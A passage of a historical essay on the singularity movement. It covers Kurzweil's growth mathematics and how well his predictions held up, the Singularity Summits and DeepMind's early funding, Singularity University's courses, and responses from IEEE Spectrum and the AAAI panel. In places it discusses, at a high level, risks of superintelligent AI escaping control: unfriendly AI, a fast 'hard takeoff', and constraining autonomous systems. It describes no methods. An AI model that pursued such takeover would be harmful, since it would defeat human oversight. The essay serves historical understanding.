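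Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. He expected that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, and he placed a bet on it. He knew that hardware was not enough, and planned to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that this would be ready in time because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year. But data about the brain can double every year while understanding of it grows much more slowly. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never converts the growth in understanding into a number of years, so he gives no basis for linking it to 2029. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, later attacked the same step in the argument.

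### The mathematics

In the book's appendix, Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he derives the growth of computing from a small model. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, *V* is the computing power that a given sum buys, and *t* is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

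*V* = *c*₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Putting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows exponentially:

*W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*)

Here *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start. This predicts a constant doubling time, and Kurzweil's data did not have one. By his count, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. So he adds the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, and assumes that these grow exponentially too:

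*N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)*W*

The percentage growth rate of knowledge now rises exponentially itself. The solution, written so that *W* equals *W*₀ at the start, is a double exponential:

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄)(e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1)]

A double exponential becomes enormous very quickly, but it has a finite value in every year. A mathematical singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, and for that the growth has to depend on knowledge more strongly. The simplest case is d*W*/d*t* = *kW*², whose solution is:

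*W* = *W*₀/(1 − *kW*₀*t*)

The denominator reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kW*₀). With *W*₀ = 1 and *k* = 0.02, this happens in year 50. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into half a century. In a double exponential the doublings get shorter as well, but not fast enough to fit infinitely many into any finite time. The three kinds of growth look much alike at first, as these values show when all three start at 1 and grow by 2% a year at the outset (in the middle column, resources also grow by 2% a year):

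| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | d*W*/d*t* = 0.02*W*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 | 595 | none |
| 150 | 20 | 194 million | none |

Kurzweil knew about the third case and rejected it. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thought the data fitted a double exponential. His own model therefore contains no mathematical singularity. In the book's first chapter, he describes growth rates that are "still finite" but so extreme that they appear to rupture history, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves. Because the equations single out no year, he had to choose 2045 by judging how much change was enough.

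Which of the two outcomes follows depends on assumptions that look minor. Kurzweil also derives the double exponential from a network effect, in which knowledge becomes more useful as more of it connects. He takes the value of a network with *n* members to be proportional to *n* log *n*. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed *n*², which Kurzweil thought too high because doubling the size of the internet makes it worth more to each user, but not twice as much. His argument is reasonable for the internet, but if the effect on knowledge followed Metcalfe's formula, the growth rate would contain a *W*² term and the model would become infinite on a definite date.

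The assumption about resources matters in the same way. Kurzweil assumes that *N* grows independently of knowledge, although he also writes that the growing power of technology drives economic growth. If resources grew in proportion to knowledge, *NV* would be proportional to *W*², and the model would again produce a singularity. Something like this could happen if computers did the research, because more computing power would then mean more researchers as well as better tools. That is close to Good's intelligence explosion. As Kurzweil says, physical limits would keep growth from becoming infinite, but growth could look very different from a smooth curve for a long time before it reached them.

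For actual dates the appendix uses a curve fitted to twentieth-century machines. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The curve reaches one human brain, 10¹⁶, around 2023, and ten billion brains, 10²⁶, around 2049. The second date is a few years later than the "mid-2040s" in the main argument. An error in the estimate of the brain's capacity has little effect on these dates. Kurzweil's alternative figure of 10¹⁹, for a simulation that captures the details of every neuron and connection, is a thousand times higher but delays the first date by only about nine years.

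A change in the trend matters much more. On the curve, $1,000 bought 10^9.4 calculations per second in 2000, about 55 doublings short of 10²⁶. It would buy 10²⁶ around 2055 if the figure doubled every year, or around 2110 if it doubled every two years, as the Extropians had assumed.

### Grading the predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in enough detail that at least some of his predictions could be checked. After 2009 had passed, he reviewed his 147 predictions for that year and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his count, 86% were entirely or essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count in which he divided the same book into 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

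Kurzweil graded his own predictions leniently. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He had also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and he counted this as true because the army used some and he had never claimed they would be common. He rated some predictions "essentially correct" even though they were still a few years from coming true, on the grounds that he had made his forecasts by decade. Others then repeated the 86% figure, including Peter Diamandis, his partner in Singularity University, whom Luu quotes in *futurist predictions*.

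Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a more impartial assessment. He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on a futurology forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each took the statements in a separate random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, which produced 531 assessments in total. Armstrong gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told the assessors not to penalise trivial predictions and not to give ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt. A person in 1999 had to have been able to understand a prediction and profit from it.

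*Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that 42% of the assessments were true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, which Malo Bourgon organised through the volunteering site Youtopia, made 204 assessments and was harsher. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 105 statements, 34 assessors and 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports much worse results: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

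| Who graded, and for which year | Statements | Right or nearly right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

These percentages are less reliable than they look. One assessor pointed out that Kurzweil had predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, with local roads still mostly conventional. Under the method used, this became two predictions, one false and one true, although the second took no foresight. Different people would also divide the book differently, as Kurzweil himself did when he went from 108 predictions to 147.

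Armstrong thought that even 30% accuracy was far better than chance for claims this specific, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair for the 2009 predictions, though nobody in the discussion that followed could say what the chance rate was. It is harder to defend for the 2019 predictions. Kurzweil's defenders suggest that he predicts the right events but dates them about ten years too early, which would still be a serious fault because his method is supposed to predict the timing.

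The assessors unanimously judged five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 false, and all five concerned virtual reality, convincing artificial touch, or projected images of distant people. Some of his software predictions, such as live captions and machine translation in conversation, came true, though only shortly before the deadline. Kurzweil regards his graphs of price and performance as his most important predictions, and the absence of a predicted product doesn't refute them. But his predictions for 2029 and 2045 are also about what people will be able to do with cheap computing, the kind of prediction he got wrong most often.

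### The Summits

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel, an investor and PayPal co-founder, started it, and Thiel funded it. The meetings then moved between the San Francisco Bay Area and New York until October 2012, after which Singularity University bought the event. Offshoots ran in Melbourne from 2010.

The organisers invited sceptics as well as believers. The speakers at Stanford included Max More, Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who opposed re-engineering human beings, and Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted that people were anywhere near understanding their own minds. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and Google's research director Peter Norvig spoke in 2007. The 2008 speakers included Vinge, Intel's chief technology officer Justin Rattner and the sceptical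 science journalist John Horgan. Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil that year, also spoke.

Later programmes were even broader. In 2011 David Ferrucci, who had led the team behind IBM's question-answering computer Watson, appeared alongside Ken Jennings, the quiz champion it had beaten. Speakers in 2012 included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher sceptical of predictions of imminent superintelligence.

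The journalist Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, calls the 2010 audience "messianic", based on talk titles such as "Replacing Our Bodies" and "AI against Aging". The titles support him, but the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the professional debunker James Randi spoke at the same meeting. This mixture helped the Institute. Working scientists who would never have joined SL4 could speak on their own subjects, and their presence made the Institute's ideas look more respectable than any manifesto could, though it didn't mean they accepted those ideas.

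### Two views from one platform

Kurzweil is on the speaker lists for all seven Summits and Yudkowsky on five. They agreed that machines would surpass human intelligence, probably within decades, and that this would be the most important event in history. Their disagreements started with who would exist after it.

In Kurzweil's account, people become the superintelligence. He writes that our technology will be "indistinguishable from ourselves", and he counts its growth as growth in our own intelligence. Such a superintelligence would have no reason to harm humanity, because it would be humanity with more computing power. Yudkowsky expected the first superintelligence to be a separate program that would be dangerous unless its makers had first solved the problem of friendliness.

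Kurzweil gave a whole chapter to the "promise and peril" of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including a passage on protection from "unfriendly" AI, Yudkowsky's term. But his reassurance holds only if people merge with the machines as fast as the machines improve. He predicted that computers would reach the human level in 2029, sixteen years before the singularity. For at least part of that time, machines as capable as people could exist without being part of anyone. If they could improve themselves quickly, the merger might come too late to help.

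Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's attitudes follow fairly closely from their views on the speed of change. On a smooth curve, people have time to see each stage coming, enhance themselves and correct their mistakes. Kurzweil heads his explanation of that curve with a quotation from the futurist Michael Anissimov, who expects a self-improving intelligence to cause "a fundamental discontinuity". The smooth curve excludes such a discontinuity, which Yudkowsky wanted people to prepare for.

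Thiel, who paid for the conference, said at the 2009 Summit that his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long, according to Hodson, because the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. He said this worried him more than a robot uprising, the kind of risk that the conference's host existed to reduce.

### DeepMind and LessWrong

The most consequential meeting connected with the Summits was a short conversation about chess between Demis Hassabis and Thiel. Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former games designer, wanted to found a company to build artificial general intelligence, a program that could perform intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Hodson writes that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the 2010 Summit, mainly to get one minute with Thiel.

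In a sober talk in San Francisco that August, Hassabis proposed borrowing the brain's general methods, such as the way it replays experiences during sleep to learn from them. He rejected both writing down all the rules of thought and copying the brain's physical networks, which he compared to mapping every star in the universe. The name DeepMind appeared in public for the first time in the corner of his opening slide.

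Hassabis spoke to Thiel at a party at Thiel's home. According to Business Insider, citing the New York Times, Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so instead of pitching his company he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. Legg was also on the Summit programme that year. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million (£1.4 million) of the £2 million that Hodson says the company raised.

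Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who spoke at the 2011 Summit, also invested in DeepMind. Correcting the statement that *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explains that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million.

Hassabis might well have found the money elsewhere, so the Summit doesn't deserve all the credit or blame. Still, the Institute had warned for years about careless AI projects, and its conference introduced one of the most ambitious AI projects to that project's main early investor. The Institute had wanted to attract people who took superhuman AI seriously, and naturally some of them wanted to build it.

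Others argued about it, mostly on LessWrong. Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009 to discuss how to think more accurately, and readers who came for that also found his case for worrying about AI. The site did much of what SL4 had done, for a far larger audience, and many people both used it and spoke at the Summits. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote for LessWrong before he became the Institute's director, spoke at the 2012 Summit, as did Armstrong. Three months later Armstrong published his grading of Kurzweil's predictions on LessWrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) included those predictions among its five case studies, along with the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field.

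## The founding and teaching of Singularity University, 2008 to 2012

When Peter Diamandis spoke at the 2008 Summit, he and Kurzweil had just founded a school they had not yet announced. It had little in common with Yudkowsky's institute apart from the word "singularity". Diamandis wanted talented people from many fields to learn about fast-improving technologies and then apply them to problems such as hunger and disease, preferably by starting companies.

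### From a space school to Singularity University

In 1987, Diamandis and two friends, Bob Richards and Todd Hawley, had launched a similar venture, the International Space University, which offered a summer crash course in everything to do with space. By 2009 it had grown from a quirky programme for aspiring astronauts into a respected, accredited institution, according to *Saviours of mankind?*, a Financial Times article republished in The Irish Times.

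Then Diamandis read *The Singularity Is Near* and shared it with Richards. In Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009), an eyewitness account of the school's first summer, Richards recalls that they considered teaching Kurzweil's ideas at the space university but decided there was enough material for a separate university. Diamandis also changed his diet and began taking supplements, as Kurzweil did in the hope of living longer.

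Diamandis approached Kurzweil in late 2007. Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?* says he did so over dinner. The founding meeting took place on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Mountain View, California. The organisers asked the guests to keep it confidential, but the technology writer Nicholas Carr obtained a group photograph and described the meeting on his blog, Rough Type. The speakers included Kurzweil, the Ames director Pete Worden, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the Google co-founder Larry Page, and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for a cure for ageing.

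Page told the meeting that 99.99999% of people were not working on anything that could change the world, and that somebody should train them to do so. By his figure, fewer than 700 people on Earth were doing such work. The school's executive director still had the quotation in his slides four years later (Ismail, 2012, *SU General Briefing*).

At the meeting Diamandis said the school would "assemble, educate and inspire a cadre of leaders" who would try to understand and "facilitate the development" of exponentially advancing technologies and guide them "to the best benefit of humanity and its environment". Kurzweil announced the school on 3 February 2009 at the TED conference in Long Beach, California. By then the mission ended with the phrase "in order to address humanity's grand challenges", according to the launch release reproduced in SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA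 Ames Campus* (2009). The founders meant problems on the scale of poverty, disease, energy and the environment.

### What NASA and Google contributed

NASA's main contribution was to lease the school space in the research park at Ames. The agency's first announcement described a larger role, listing Worden among the founders and quoting him as "proud to help launch" the school. In a clarification added to the same release, NASA (2009) explained that Worden had hosted the founding conference and that he and some of his staff had advised the founders. No NASA employee had a financial interest in the school or helped to run it, though employees could lecture there or enrol as students.

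Still, the location was valuable, and some people probably took the lease for an endorsement by NASA. Visitors passed a guard booth and drove through a campus where NASA tested aircraft and ran space missions, and Worden told the first students "Welcome to Starfleet" at the opening ceremony, according to Diamandis's own account in HuffPost, *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009).

Google was the first "Corporate Founder", the school's term for its main company sponsors. Digital Trends' *From Google And NASA, Singularity U* reports that Google initially gave $1 million, while The Irish Times reports $250,000. The Irish Times figure is perhaps the better one, because it comes from a longer report whose author visited the school and interviewed its staff. The investment firm ePlanet Ventures also became a corporate founder, and a dozen "associate founders" contributed money, time and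 contacts. Later sponsors included Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech.

NASA and Google became cautious once the school was public. Worden declined an interview, and nobody else at NASA would speak on the record. Google eventually offered Chris DiBona, who ran its open-source programme. He was enthusiastic about bringing different fields together but admitted that some of it "feels very science fiction to me".

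Salim Ismail, the first executive director, was responsible for turning the idea into a timetable. He had run Yahoo's in-house incubator for new products and had not read any of Kurzweil's books. The school began as a non-profit with three full-time employees and about thirty teachers, most of them volunteers.

Singularity University has never been accredited as a university, unlike the space school Diamandis modelled it on, and it awards no degrees. According to Singularity University's *Does Singularity offer degrees and accreditation?*, people who complete the executive course receive a certificate, and anyone who wants academic credit has to negotiate it with their own university. Diamandis said from the start that he was not trying to compete with universities like MIT or Stanford. He thought they trained people too narrowly, and complained to Popular Science about students who spend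 years on one ion channel in one neuron.

### The first class

About 1,200 people applied for the first summer course, and the school admitted 40, from 13 countries. The fee was $25,000, including room and board, but the school gave out about two dozen scholarships, so only about 16 students paid the full price.

The students seemed "almost pathologically grounded" to the Popular Science reporter, who had expected science-fiction enthusiasts. One was finishing a doctorate in computer science and computational biology at MIT. Others advised the president of Israel and the prime minister of Canada. Most were more interested in starting businesses than in computing in 2045. Yonatan Adiri, the Israeli adviser, had read Kurzweil's book only because the president, Shimon Peres, gave it to him. He concluded that every part of the world was changing rapidly and that the people who understood the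 new technologies would do best.

This business-minded attitude also appeared in class. In a session on cooling the planet by spraying seawater into the air to make clouds, students and teachers discussed who would pay for it. One student, who had run e-business for the consulting firm Accenture, suggested making the clouds in the shape of a Nike logo or selling advertising space on them.

The school planned to take 120 students in 2010 but took 80, who came from 35 countries and were about 30 years old on average. The school also found students through contests abroad, which asked entrants for an idea that would help a million people in their own region. Winners received a place worth about $30,000. According to Ismail's slides, a pilot contest in Brazil produced 230 projects in two months.

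### The Graduate Studies Program

The summer course, called the Graduate Studies Program, lasted nine weeks in 2009 and ten from 2010. It had no tests or papers. In the first year it had three parts of about three weeks each:

1. Lectures on all ten of the school's subjects, for eight to ten hours a day. They ranged from AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology to energy, space, law and finance. In four hours one day, students heard Vint Cerf on the origins of the internet, which he had helped to design, Merkle on the basics of nanotechnology, and the astronaut Dan Barry on risky situations in space exploration.
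2. Closer study of one subject, preferably a new one. An expert in nanotechnology might choose energy, for example.
3. A team project that could improve the lives of a billion people within ten years. The school called this "Ten to the Ninth Power", or 10⁹+.

Site visits and demonstrations filled some of the remaining time. One group spent a morning in a zeppelin over the Bay Area, observing clouds and learning how a small aerospace business works. That afternoon Melanie Swan, a hedge-fund manager, taught them about forecasting. The students nodded and kept typing as she predicted that people would be able to simulate an entire human brain by 2018 and might be able to back up a person's mind even sooner, but neither had happened by 2018.

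In 2010 Ismail moved the practical problems to the beginning of the program, a change he described in *The New York Times explained* (2010), a reply to a long New York Times article about the school. In the first week, experts explained what people had already tried in home energy, clean water, food production and waste reuse, and why some of it had failed. Students then studied the technologies until the halfway point and spent the remaining five weeks on their projects. This was sensible because in the original order students could become attached to a technology before they knew whether anyone needed it.

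The first year's four projects show how students interpreted the billion-person goal. One team designed Gettaround (later Getaround), a service that let people rent out their cars when they weren't using them. In one weekend the team built a phone application that found, unlocked and started a car remotely. Sarah Sclarsic, a medical student on the team, said the team chose transport because existing technology could address it, unlike cancer or poverty. Two other teams worked on disaster response by smartphone and on applications for the slow mobile networks common in poorer countries.

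The last team, Acasa, wanted to build cheap houses by squeezing concrete out of a computer-controlled nozzle. It said building a one-storey house would take two days and 70% less energy than usual. The machine's inventor, Behrokh Khoshnevis of the University of Southern California, had joined the team. At the final presentation, the team asked for $10 million and sixteen months to finish a prototype and get it approved. The audience, which included venture capitalists, asked how shantytowns would provide sewers and water for so many permanent houses. One man thought both the price and the schedule were optimistic.

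These presentations were more like investor pitches than examinations, and Ismail measured the results by the number of companies started. His 2012 slides list four start-ups from the 2009 projects, ten from 2010 and eleven from 2011. One of the later ones, Matternet, planned to use small electric aircraft to deliver goods to the billion people without access to an all-season road. The count is some evidence that the course got people to start companies, but it doesn't measure how many lives those companies improved, which was the school's goal.

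### The executive courses

Managers and investors could take a shorter version. The school originally planned a three-day course for chief executives and a ten-day course for other managers, starting in November 2009. By 2010 it was advertising a nine-day course for $15,000, according to its slides, Singularity University (2010). By December 2012 the course lasted seven days and cost up to $12,000, according to *On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* (2013). A small humanoid robot welcomed that class.

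| Course | Length | Price | Class size | Price per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer course, 2009 | 9 weeks | $25,000 | 40 | about $400 |
| Executive course, 2010 | 9 days | $15,000 | up to 40 | about $1,670 |
| Executive course, December 2012 | 7 days | up to $12,000 | about 80 | up to $1,710 |

At these prices, eighty executives could bring in up to $960,000 in a week. Eighty summer students would have brought in $2 million over ten weeks if all had paid $25,000, but many had scholarships. The executive course also ran several times a year. So the school had a clear financial reason to give executives more attention, even though Ismail called the summer course "the heart of Singularity University".

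The executive course covered AI and robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology, medicine, computer networks, and energy. The school promised to use lectures, workshops, and company visits to show participants what laboratories were developing and how it might change their industry in the next three to ten years. It also offered a five-day course on the future of medicine, a course on security, and courses of one to three days designed for particular companies or governments.

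### Exponential technologies

The main lesson of all these courses was about what the school called "exponential technologies", fields such as computing and genomics whose cost or performance it said improves by repeated doubling. Diamandis told the first class that humans had evolved to think "locally" and "linearly", and that the school would teach them to think "globally" and "exponentially". Every team's final presentation in 2009 included a graph of an exponential curve.

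Diamandis usually illustrates exponential growth with a walk. Thirty steps of one metre each cover 30 metres. If the walker instead starts with one metre and doubles the distance thirty times, the result is 2³⁰ metres, or about 1.07 billion, which is roughly 27 times round the equator. The walker has covered only about 33 kilometres after the first fifteen doublings, and half of the final distance comes from the last one. Kurzweil uses lily pads to make the same point with smaller numbers.

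Something like this did happen in computing. Kurzweil told Popular Science that computation per dollar had improved a billionfold since he was a student at MIT, about forty years earlier, and that this was "going to happen again". A billion is almost exactly thirty doublings, so by his figures computation per dollar doubled about every sixteen months.

But past doublings don't guarantee future ones, because many technologies follow an S-curve and slow down near a limit. Suppose a second walker also starts at one metre and nearly doubles the distance each time, but can never go further than 1,000 kilometres. With *L* as the limit in metres, a standard S-curve gives the distance after *n* steps as:

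*d* = *L*/(1 + (*L* − 1)/2ⁿ)

| Steps | One metre each | Doubling | Doubling with a limit of 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 m | 1,024 m | 1,023 m |
| 15 | 15 m | 32.8 km | 31.7 km |
| 20 | 20 m | 1,049 km | 512 km |
| 25 | 25 m | 33,554 km | 971 km |
| 30 | 30 m | 1.07 million km | 999 km |

After ten steps the two walkers are about a metre apart, and after fifteen they still differ by only 3%. After thirty, one has gone more than a thousand times as far as the other. Someone with only the first fifteen measurements would find it very hard to tell which kind of growth it was. People do underestimate doubling, as the illustration suggests, but it doesn't show whether a particular technology will keep doubling, which is what an investor needs to know.

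Kurzweil appeals to the law of accelerating returns, and in computing, new technologies have repeatedly replaced old ones. But the school also taught subjects such as space and medicine, where it is much less clear what to measure, let alone whether it doubles. Diamandis extended the argument as far as food, telling The Irish Times that tiny robots would soon make it cheaply from algae or dirt, reasoning that food is only a rearrangement of atoms.

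Diamandis later summarised the typical course of an exponential technology in "six Ds". Photography is a good example:

1. Digitised: a picture becomes data, so it can benefit from progress in computing.
2. Deceptive: early improvements are too small to impress anyone. A camera that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 megapixels has doubled its resolution and still takes terrible pictures.
3. Disruptive: after ten doublings the camera has 10 megapixels and takes customers away from film.
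4. Demonetised: people stop paying for film and developing, because another picture costs almost nothing.
5. Dematerialised: the camera itself disappears into the phone.
6. Democratised: almost anyone can take and share pictures.

The list describes photography well, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. In the second, deceptive stage, a technology that is about to grow quickly looks much like one that never will, so an entrepreneur whose product is improving slowly can always say it is still in that stage.

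It also applies badly to things that people can't turn into data. A computer can store the plan of a house, but someone still has to pay for the concrete, the land and the drains. In slides Ismail presented in May 2012, Acasa's machine was building eight-foot walls and the next step was to commercialise it. The team could already build walls in 2009.

The billion-person goal also required extremely fast growth. A company that starts with one customer needs about thirty doublings to reach a billion, which over ten years means one every four months. If it starts with a thousand customers, it needs twenty, or one every six months. A website might manage this, because an extra user costs very little. A company that makes houses or aircraft would find it much harder, even if the computers inside them improved every year. When The Irish Times pressed Ismail on whether the school would really solve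 global problems, he was more modest, saying that just bringing people up to date on the technology would be "an accomplishment and a full-time job".

### How much the school taught about the singularity

The school taught very little about the singularity itself. *On the exponential curve inside Singularity University* states that the school didn't teach it. Diamandis said in 2009 that he used the word as a catch-all for powerful, exponentially growing technologies, and that he was "not promoting or predicting what people might call 'the Singularity'". He also stressed that the school had no connection with other groups that used the name. Richards admitted that the founders had discussed the name's advantages and disadvantages, including the risk that people would call the school "the Church of Ray". Popular Science concluded that Kurzweil's main role was to attract attention and good teachers.

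The topic did come up, as it had in Swan's class, and the first students watched *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil. But by 2012 the summer course had twelve subjects, and none was named after the singularity or AI safety. One covered AI and robotics, and another covered policy, law and ethics.

Ismail insisted in his reply to the New York Times that the curriculum spent "significant time on the risks" of new technologies. His examples were that year's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the financial crisis. Marc Goodman, whom the school's slides describe as a futurist for the FBI, ran the policy, law and ethics course, and the separate security course covered information and personal security. The school therefore seems to have been more concerned with accidents and crime than with a machine that might pursue the wrong goal. Course titles are weak evidence, though, because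 a lecturer on AI could easily have discussed such a machine without the school listing it as a subject.

Ismail's reasons for studying these technologies were close to the Singularity Institute's. He thought the technologies were probably coming whether people liked it or not, and that even a small chance of such large effects justified a place to study them. Yudkowsky, starting from similar premises, wanted a few researchers to work out how to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built a dangerous one, while Singularity University wanted many more people to understand and use AI.

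Whether those two aims conflict depends on the speed of change, which Kurzweil and Yudkowsky already disagreed about. If change followed Kurzweil's smooth curve, well-informed leaders would be useful. If Yudkowsky was right that AI would reach superintelligence very quickly, a general education in technology would help little, and encouraging more people to build AI could make things worse.

The school's customers had little reason to settle this question, because the executive course covered only the next three to ten years. For the class of 2012, that period ended in 2022 at the latest, seven years before Kurzweil expected human-level AI and twenty-three years before he expected the singularity.

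## How AI researchers and philosophers answered, 2008 to 2012

In 2008, while Diamandis was planning his school, people outside the movement began to respond to it in a more organised way. Many rejected the forecast because they thought human intelligence was far too complicated for engineers to match by 2045. Some objected to the community, especially its hope of escaping death. Several prominent AI researchers shared one or both of these objections but still broadly agreed that somebody should study how to control very capable machines.

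### The IEEE Spectrum report

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity. In their announcement, reproduced in Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), the editors complained that the debate was "too rarely a real argument" and involved too much fixation on avoiding death. They expected computers and biology to make life more interesting whether or not anyone lived forever.

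The magazine commissioned essays from people who disagreed with one another. They included the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, and Vinge, whose essay came last. John Horgan's essay called the singularity a religious vision. The editors also asked for shorter opinions from a panel of scientists and technologists that included Douglas Hofstadter, Steven Pinker, Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, and Jeff Hawkins, who had created the Palm handheld computer and then turned to theories of the brain.

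Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* lists Moore and Hawkins among the prominent doubters. Moore's doubts were awkward for the movement because its forecasts relied so heavily on his law. But he could expect chips to keep improving and still doubt that they would lead to superhuman intelligence.

Hofstadter's objection was partly about whether anyone should want the singularity. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes a separate interview from that month, in which he said he preferred a world where computers were "still very very stupid". He thought that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, it would certainly "spell the end of human life", while Kurzweil expected much the same change and called it a merger.

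Nordmann (2008) gave the bluntest rejection in *Singular Simplicity*, whose subtitle calls the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". He thought the story's boldness helped protect it from doubt. When someone takes the idea of exponential growth to its logical conclusion, readers are so busy confronting superintelligent machines and robots in the bloodstream that they stop doubting it. This might explain why the story attracts people, but it doesn't show that the story is false. That would take a separate argument that the growth will stop.

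Koch and Tononi argue in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) that a machine could be conscious, because consciousness depends only on mathematics, logic and the laws of nature. In their theory, Φ is the amount of information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. A single light sensor that is either on or off has a Φ of one bit. A camera chip with a million of these sensors can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, but each sensor works alone, so the chip as a whole has a Φ of zero. A person's experience can't be divided into independent parts like this, and Koch and Tononi think this is what makes a brain different.

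They also proposed a test in which someone shows a machine a picture and asks it to briefly describe the things in the picture and how they are related. They thought no program of the time came close to passing. Programs have since become good at describing pictures, but it is still unclear whether they are conscious, so the test probably measures ability more than experience.

The magazine's introduction treated a conscious machine as central to every version of the singularity. Consciousness is central to uploading, because nobody would want to move into a computer that had no experiences, but Good's argument doesn't depend on it. A machine that could design better machines would start an intelligence explosion whether or not it was conscious.

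Brooks was more favourable, at least in principle. He wrote that people are machines made of billions of biomolecules, and that if scientists learn the rules governing the brain, nothing should prevent engineers from reproducing them in silicon and steel. His argument is a reason to expect human-level AI eventually, but it can't be used to estimate how long learning the rules will take.

Vinge defended the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which an experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. His two reasons, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*, were how fast malicious software could spread, as the Slammer worm had shown, and the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals. The worm is weak evidence, because it copied itself across existing computers without becoming more intelligent. The comparison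 with early humans is better, because intelligence made the difference, but it gives no particular reason to expect a change within hours.

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, gave a more official response. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. AAAI asked them to examine the "myths and potential realities" behind anxieties about AI's long-term future, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines, or policies to constrain autonomous systems.

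AI researchers responded partly because of the movement's success. In the interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) write that some panelists saw a sense of urgency among non-experts, and they give the book and forthcoming film *The Singularity Is Near* as an example.

The panelists discussed the subject by e-mail and phone in three subgroups for several months, then met for three days at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which allowed them to modify genetic material. Horvitz and Selman wanted to suggest a similar sense of responsibility, but they did not think the situations were alike. The biologists had recently halted some of their research and needed to decide quickly what to do, while AI had progressed gradually, at a pace that AI researchers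 openly called somewhat disappointing.

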